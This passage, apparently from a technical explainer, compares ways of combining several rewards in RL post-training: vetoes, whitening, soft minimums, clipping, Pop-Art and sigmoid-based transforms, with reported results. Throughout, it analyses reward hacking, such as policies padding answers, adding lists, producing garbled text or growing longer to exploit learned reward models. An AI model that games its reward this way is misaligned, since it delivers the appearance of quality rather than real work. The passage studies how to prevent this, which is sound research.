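With a learned reward, a condition can also stop a high score from offsetting a failure the reward model doesn't detect. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines one preference model, trained on about 5 million human votes, with two checklist rewards. One checks that the image contains what the prompt asked for, and the other penalizes unwanted additions. All three rewards are normalized over the current batch, then given a weight of 1.

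A gate turns off the penalty for additions unless a language model has classified the prompt as strict. Someone who asks for an Impressionist country road probably won't mind an extra figure. For exploits that the team has already found, such as garbled text that nobody requested, a detector can veto the preference reward. If $z$ is the normalized preference score and $v$ is 1 for a flagged image and 0 otherwise, training uses

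$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

A flagged image loses any positive preference score but keeps a negative one. The policy gets no bonus for avoiding the exploit, since a bonus would give it another reward to exploit.

The researchers trained the image model FLUX.2 with two preference models, their own Arena model and the public PickScore. The figures measure how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's images to the original's.

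| Change | With the Arena model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for additions on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Penalty only on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Detector result added as a reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Detector result used as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The first two rows have no detectors, so comparing the second row with the fourth shows that the vetoes didn't improve the overall win rate. They did change the failures. Averaging the parameters of the two trained models gave 66.0% with the Arena model and 62.6% with PickScore. Each result comes from one seed and the best of five checkpoints.

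A veto would make the earlier padded answers lose overall, but only because they also do badly on accuracy. When one answer in ten is padded, the normalized thoroughness scores average 2.9 for padded answers and −0.32 for ordinary ones. The veto cuts the padded score to 0, which is still above the ordinary average. The padded answers also still inflate the standard deviation used to normalize the scores, so differences in thoroughness between ordinary answers count for less than a third of their intended size. Calculating the mean and standard deviation without flagged outputs would fix both problems.

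Vetoes also work only against exploits that someone has already seen. The researchers designed their detectors after examining 205 failures of a model they had already trained, so the detectors would miss a new exploit.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a softer limit in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. They rescale a reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. If an answer scores below 0.5 on a separate checklist, they cap its reward-model score at the checklist score. This prevents fluency from masking a missed requirement, but the comparison between the two scores depends on how they rescaled the raw reward-model scores.

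### Rewards that overlap

As shown earlier, positively correlated rewards reinforce each other when summed, even if each has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, the conditioned length reward has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.58. Their covariances with the total are then 1.17 and 0.88, so length's covariance is about 75% of correctness's, although its weight is only 30% as large.

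Whitening removes this overlap by multiplying the vector of normalized rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their correlation matrix. The resulting components are uncorrelated and stay as close as possible to the original rewards. The method then applies the designer's weights to those components.

Olaleye and colleagues show that this can reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted $a > b > 0$, the lighter one gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds

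$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55, so in the length example whitening would slightly favour longer answers among equally correct ones. In one mathematics run, the correctness and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. Whitening changed the weights from 1 and 0.3 to 2.94 and −2.01, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Their other results were mixed. On tool calling with three rewards, whitening combined with batch-level normalization gave a 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO over seven seeds, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. With two rewards, even the training reward was lower. They also point out that correlation between the rewards needs no correction if the designer's weights apply to the raw rewards.

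Bai and colleagues at Meituan combine whitening with a different replacement for z-scores. They sort each group's scores, compress large gaps between neighbours with a logarithm, and map the positions onto a normal distribution. This prevents one outlier from accounting for most of the group's advantage, which can happen with z-scores. They estimate the correlations used for whitening with a moving average, which brings back some of the lag that group normalization avoids.

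On a smaller test model, the full method reached 83.6% accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test, compared with 78.6% for GDPO. The model's score on a creative-writing test fell from 30.1 before training to 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with the full method. On the large LongCat-Flash model, the method was compared only with GRPO. It did much better on writing and about as well on mathematics and code, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of decorrelation from the effect of scaling the rewards separately.

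The whitening step probably did less to balance the rewards than its name suggests. Three of the four tasks had only two rewards, with equal weights. If both normalized rewards have the same variance and their correlation is $\rho$, whitening multiplies their sum by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and leaves their relative weights unchanged. Because $\rho$ can differ between tasks, whitening can change how much one task counts relative to another, which might explain why whitening alone raised the IFEval score to 81.3%.

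*CorrGRPO* (2026) adds a correlation-based correction to GDPO's final batch step. The correction multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it can't rebalance the rewards either. The paper presents the correction as compatible with GDPO but doesn't claim that combining them always improves on GDPO alone.

### Penalizing disagreement

GDPO's sum still lets a very high score on one reward compensate for a very low score on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average of the $M$ normalized rewards $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ with a soft minimum:

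$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right).$$

When $k$ is close to zero, the advantage is approximately the average of the scores, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest score. When the scores differ only slightly, it is roughly their average minus $k/2$ times their variance. An output with scores of 2 and −2 has the same average as one with two zeros, but with $k = 1$ its advantage is −1.33 instead of 0.

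The formula also limits how much one runaway score can raise the result. The result never exceeds the lowest score by more than $\ln(M)/k$, which is 0.69 for two rewards and $k = 1$. If an answer scores −2 on accuracy, its result stays below −1.3 no matter how high its thoroughness score is.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, using 5 to 17 pass/fail criteria per question as separate rewards. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a language model grades against criteria written by physicians. These are averages over five seeds for the 14-billion-parameter model:

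| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the weighted sum of criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO largely avoided the late collapse that affected the other two methods. At its best checkpoint, GDPO did no better than the plain weighted sum for this model or either of the two smaller ones, whereas Liu and colleagues found that GDPO consistently does better. The way the weights were applied may partly explain the difference. Montero and colleagues applied the dataset's priority for each criterion before normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels these priorities, so GDPO and RVPO treated minor and essential criteria alike, while the weighted sum kept the distinction.

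A soft minimum also gives more influence to whichever reward scores an output lowest, even if that low score is a mistake. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's verdicts with coin flips, that criterion received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 2.10 times under a strict minimum. On tool calling, which had only two rewards, RVPO, GDPO and GRPO finished within 1.5 percentage points of one another.

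## Do clipping and bounded rewards prevent domination?

RVPO's soft minimum limits how far one very high score can raise the combined result. Engineers can also limit each score before adding it to the others, either by clipping it at a fixed value or by using a bounded reward that levels off gradually. Both methods keep an extreme score, such as 12, from counting in full, but they also cause each reward's influence on the total to shift as the policy's outputs change.

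### Clipping in Atari games

Clipping became standard in research on Atari video games, where scores vary greatly in size between games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same settings for seven games by turning every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. This kept the learning updates to a similar size across games. The paper acknowledges that clipping also prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one.

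In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed how clipping rewards changed agents' behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but with rewards clipped at 1 it counts the same as eating a pellet. The agent therefore learns to score as often as possible rather than to earn the most points.

Their replacement, Pop-Art, normalizes the targets for the network that predicts future rewards, using a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Whenever these statistics change, it also adjusts the weights $W$ and offset $b$ of the network's last layer:

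$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

This keeps the network's predictions in game points the same. Without it, one unusually large reward would change the predictions for every other situation. If each new target has weight $\beta$ in the running statistics, the normalization also limits the size of every normalized target to at most $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$.

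With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%. It did much worse on some games, such as Time Pilot, where it went straight for a valuable mothership while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run.

Training a single agent on many games is closer to the problem of several rewards, because games with large scores can dominate the agent's updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games using Pop-Art, an adaptive normalization method. The agent's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% without clipping. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it. Clipping therefore prevented the worst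 imbalance, but adaptive normalization raised the score much further.

Later work didn't settle on one method. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping gave a higher mean score than the alternatives, and explains that many Atari games happen to reward frequent scoring. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several leading agents had switched from Pop-Art to a smooth function that compresses large values. But as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes, a clipped agent still can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even if they come from very different situations.

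### Clipped scores in RLHF

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues tested clipping on a 7-billion-parameter language model with one reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They normalized each score with the mean and standard deviation of past scores, then clipped it:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

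With a basic version of PPO, the reward scores gradually moved away from their original distribution and developed a long tail. Few published studies report a learned reward model's score distribution changing shape during training. Neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring answers to be better.

Clipping made training more stable, but only for a time. Runs with wider limits changed the policy more and reached higher rewards, but again their answers weren't necessarily better. Even with $\delta = 0.3$, the warning signs kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues expected the same collapse in a longer run. If the scores are Gaussian and the statistics are current, 76% of outputs lie beyond that limit, so most answers receive one of two values, much as in Atari. Zheng and colleagues recommend loose clipping combined with a KL penalty. Training with their final recipe, which used both, stayed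 stable for 10,000 steps.

*LongR* (2026) trains language models to reason over long documents, using a reward that can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping low scores at −1 raised the result on a long-document benchmark from 36.23% to 36.98%, with gains on all five subsets. The small improvement suggests that extreme scores were not a serious problem in that task.

### When most scores pass the limit

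A fixed clipping limit reduces a reward's influence when its scores drift far enough upward. Suppose engineers normalize a helpfulness reward with frozen statistics, give it a nominal weight of 1 and clip it at −3 and 3. Before clipping, the scores are Gaussian, and their spread stays at 1 while their average rises. When the average reaches 3, half of the outputs get the same clipped score and the effective weight is 0.58. When it reaches 5, 98% do and the effective weight is 0.08. Any other reward that started with the same weight and kept its spread then has about 13 times as much influence as the helpfulness reward.

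The policy can then give up helpfulness with almost no loss of reward until the average falls back toward the limit. The limit therefore works like the targets that Moskovitz and colleagues set for each reward, except that it applies to every output instead of the average. This is an advantage because the earlier policy, which met a target of 1.5 by scoring 12 on one answer in eight, would average only 0.19 with a limit of 1.5.

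If the limit is set where helpfulness is good enough, the designer wants the helpfulness reward to lose influence there. But a limit of three standard deviations of the initial policy's scores has no particular connection to that level.

Zheng and colleagues set the clipping limits from running statistics, so the limits move with the policy and scores don't pile up at them. But moving limits can't stop a runaway score, because rising scores raise the mean, which raises the upper limit.

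### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues, who described the trouble with adding log-odds, also proposed a smooth alternative. They want the policy to produce what the initial policy would produce if all its outputs had to be good. The ideal policy then multiplies each output's initial probability by $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$. The usual factor is $\exp(u/\beta)$, where $u$ is the reward used in training, so the two match if $u = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$.

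Wang and colleagues call an output good if a judge would prefer it to a reference output for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives that probability as a sigmoid, so the reward becomes

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary offset $C(x)$. The slope of the transformed reward is 0.98 four points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.02 four points above it, so an extra raw point counts almost fully for a poor output and hardly at all for a very good one. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the probability ratio between an output that beats the reference 99.9% of the time and one that beats it 99% of the time by 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies this ratio by 1.01.

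Adding these rewards gives the log-probability that an output is good on every criterion, if the judgements of a given output are independent. In the earlier example, where a balanced and an unbalanced output have equal raw totals, the new sum favours the balanced one by a factor of about 1.8.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each reward alone and then both together. The baseline for the combined test was a weighted sum of raw scores, with the helpfulness weight tuned between 0.1 and 0.9. This is a demanding baseline because dividing each of two rewards by a constant only changes the ratio of their weights, so tuning the weight also covers most plausible choices of frozen divisors.

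An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the initial policy's median on both qualities. Training on the transformed sum produced wins more often than the baseline at every KL divergence, and the gap was largest far from the initial policy, where the baseline overoptimized. The transformed sum also did better when Wang and colleagues used it only to pick the best of up to 191 sampled answers, so the advantage doesn't depend on PPO. Policies trained on the transformed sum scored more evenly on the two qualities than the baseline, which often scored high on one and low on the other.

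This is the best evidence that a bounded reward helps when several learned reward models are combined, but the evaluation favors the method. It measures wins on both qualities, which the transformed sum is designed to produce, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some errors. The experiment also compares trained policies without showing how the spreads changed during training.

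With a single reward, the transformed version reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than the raw reward.

### The sigmoid reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues proposed Preference As Reward (PAR), which leaves out the logarithm and averages over $M$ reference outputs from the initial policy:

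$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{(m)}_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how often a judge would prefer the output to one from the initial policy. The curve is steepest at the reference, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens toward both ends. In tests, one reference output worked about as well as ten.

Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO, using one reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions, to produce win rates adjusted for answer length. It also graded the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

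| Reward used for training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Running z-score | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to running mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

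Runs with clipping failed as completely as runs with no protection. A likely reason is that the clipping limits moved with the running mean. Fixed ceilings on the raw score, by contrast, reduced overoptimization in the same setting, and lower ceilings reduced it more. The KL coefficient was also only 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 that Zheng and colleagues used in their main test of the KL penalty. The failure fits their advice not to rely on clipping alone.

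The log-sigmoid result is worse than Wang and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Every method in this comparison apparently used the same KL coefficient, although the transformations change the reward's size relative to the KL penalty. Part of the difference between PAR and the log-sigmoid could therefore come from the penalty's relative strength.

PAR delayed overoptimization more than it improved the best policy. When training continued for a second pass over the data, its win rate stayed high while the min-max version's fell. Fu and colleagues describe the gain at the best checkpoint as limited. They also found that the reward model's predicted preference stopped tracking the judge's verdicts above about 0.8. An output reaches 0.8 when it scores only 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope there, so higher scores keep increasing the reward after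 they have stopped being reliable.

A small KL coefficient preserves the incentive to raise the score even where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Outputs 4 and 5 points above the reference differ by only 0.011 after the sigmoid. With $\beta = 0.005$, the optimal policy still multiplies the relative probability of the higher-scoring output by almost 10.

### Several bounded rewards in one sum

Fu and colleagues tested only one reward model at a time, so their results don't show how PAR behaves when several rewards are added together. The shape of its curve suggests PAR would behave quite differently from the log-sigmoid. Suppose a reward's raw scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and training moves their average relative to a fixed reference. The table gives the standard deviation after each transformation, which is the reward's effective weight if its nominal weight is 1.

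| Average relative to the reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at ±3 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The log-sigmoid gives a reward more influence as it falls below its reference and less as it rises above it, whereas the sigmoid reduces its influence in both directions. If the average accuracy reward falls four points below its reference, small improvements in accuracy barely increase the sigmoid's output, and any reward still near its own reference has about seven times as much influence. A policy trained with the sigmoid can therefore abandon one objective.

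The padded answer from earlier (−2 on accuracy, 12 on thoroughness) shows the same difference. The table compares it with the good answer (1.5 on both) and a mediocre answer that scores 0 on both. The reference score is 0 for each reward.

| Sum of | Good | Mediocre | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Scores clipped at ±3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoids | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Log-sigmoids | −0.40 | −1.39 | −2.13 |

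Clipping, sigmoids and log-sigmoids all rank the good answer first, and padding the bad answer further can't change that. But clipping and sigmoids still rank the padded answer above the mediocre one, and only log-sigmoids rank it last. The sum of sigmoids estimates the number of qualities on which an answer beats its references, so being almost certain to win on one quality can make up for probably losing on the other.

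None of the transformations corrects the thoroughness score. If the padded answer were as accurate as the good one, it would still win under the sigmoids and log-sigmoids. Its lead would shrink from 10.5 raw points to about 0.2, which would greatly reduce the incentive to pad but not remove it.

The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit. If a reward model wrongly scores an unusual answer at −40, the total drops by 40, so a single extrapolated score can still dominate by pulling the total down. Differences in raw scale also remain when scores are far below the reference. If a formatting reward's gaps are four times as wide as a helpfulness reward's, formatting still has more influence on the total when outputs do badly on both.

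### Removing the bound

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, made the opposite choice. Its safety and helpfulness reward models gave scores between 0 and 1. Instead of adding them, the training code used the safety score $R_s$ if the prompt was one that might draw an unsafe answer or if $R_s$ was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. It then reversed the sigmoid and normalized the result:

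$$\tilde R = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(R) = \log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

The Llama 2 team reversed the sigmoid to make training more stable and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. This stretches differences near the top of the range, so scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. It also restores the large incentive for tiny improvements that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove. The team checked for overoptimization by comparing their reward models with a more general one, and saw no divergence. They suggest that regular updates to the model may have helped.

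Protection against domination came from switching between the safety and helpfulness rewards. When the safety score determines the reward, helpfulness cannot offset it. But the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses on Meta's test set, and on an ordinary prompt the reward for the rest would depend on helpfulness alone.

The switch can also reward a mildly unsafe answer more than a safe but useless one. On an ordinary prompt, a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9 before normalization, while an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.8. Whitening also normalizes both rewards together, so if safety scores vary more than helpfulness scores after the sigmoid is reversed, they still do after whitening.

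### When the reference becomes outdated

Wang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both take most of their reference scores from the initial policy. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from that policy and trained a model to predict a high percentile of the answers' scores. As the policy improves, more of its outputs fall on the flat part of the curve. In the table above, the log-sigmoid's effective weight falls from 0.52 to 0.04 as the average rises from the reference to four points above it.

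Whether this is a problem depends on where the reference was set. If an answer at the reference was already good, the remaining influence should go to other objectives. If the initial policy was poor, its best answers may still be inadequate, and the reward fades while much could still improve. Wang and colleagues warn that a reference set too low makes training level off too early, and one set too high leaves the reward almost unchanged. In their combined test, they tuned the balance by moving the references instead of adding weights, because lowering the reference for one reward shifts the optimization toward the other.

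Updating the reference to match the current policy would restore the lost influence but also remove the protection. Suppose most answers are now padded, and the engineers set the thoroughness reference to their typical score of 12. An ordinary answer that scores 1.5 is then 10.5 points below the reference. After the log-sigmoid is applied, the padded answer leads by 9.8 on thoroughness, compared with 0.2 under the original reference. The outdated reference had kept the padded scores on the flat part of the curve. It is safer to raise the reference after people have checked that the higher-scoring answers are better.

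Retraining the reward model calls for scoring the same reference outputs again with the new version. If the new version scored every answer four points higher, keeping the old reference scores would reduce the slope of a log-sigmoid at the reference from 0.5 to 0.02. A constant offset like this is harmless with frozen z-scores.

### Bounds followed by group normalization

Normalizing each reward separately within a group can undo a bound. Suppose half the answers to a prompt score 4 points above the tone reference and the other half score 5 points above it. After the log-sigmoid, their rewards differ by only 0.011. GDPO would turn that difference into scores of −1 and 1, restoring the reward's full influence. To keep the effect of the bound, engineers need to add the transformed rewards first and then normalize the total, as GRPO does.

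With only one reward, GRPO's division magnifies small differences in the same way. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from PAR with GRPO than with PPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, the final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% with the raw reward, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better with the raw reward, at 84% against 81%. Their own explanation is that large rewards make PPO's score-predicting network hard to train, and GRPO has no such network.

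Engineers can also limit the advantage. When they standardize $N$ scores, a single output's advantage can reach $\sqrt{N-1}$, or 3.9 in a group of 16. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) replaces this with a bound based on the normal distribution, which is about 1.9 for 16 outputs before a further factor divides credit among tokens. The bound holds however large the rewards are, so one extreme score can't produce a huge update. But a limit applied after the rewards have been added doesn't change how much each one contributes to the total, so an answer that scores highest only because of its padding can still get the largest advantage.
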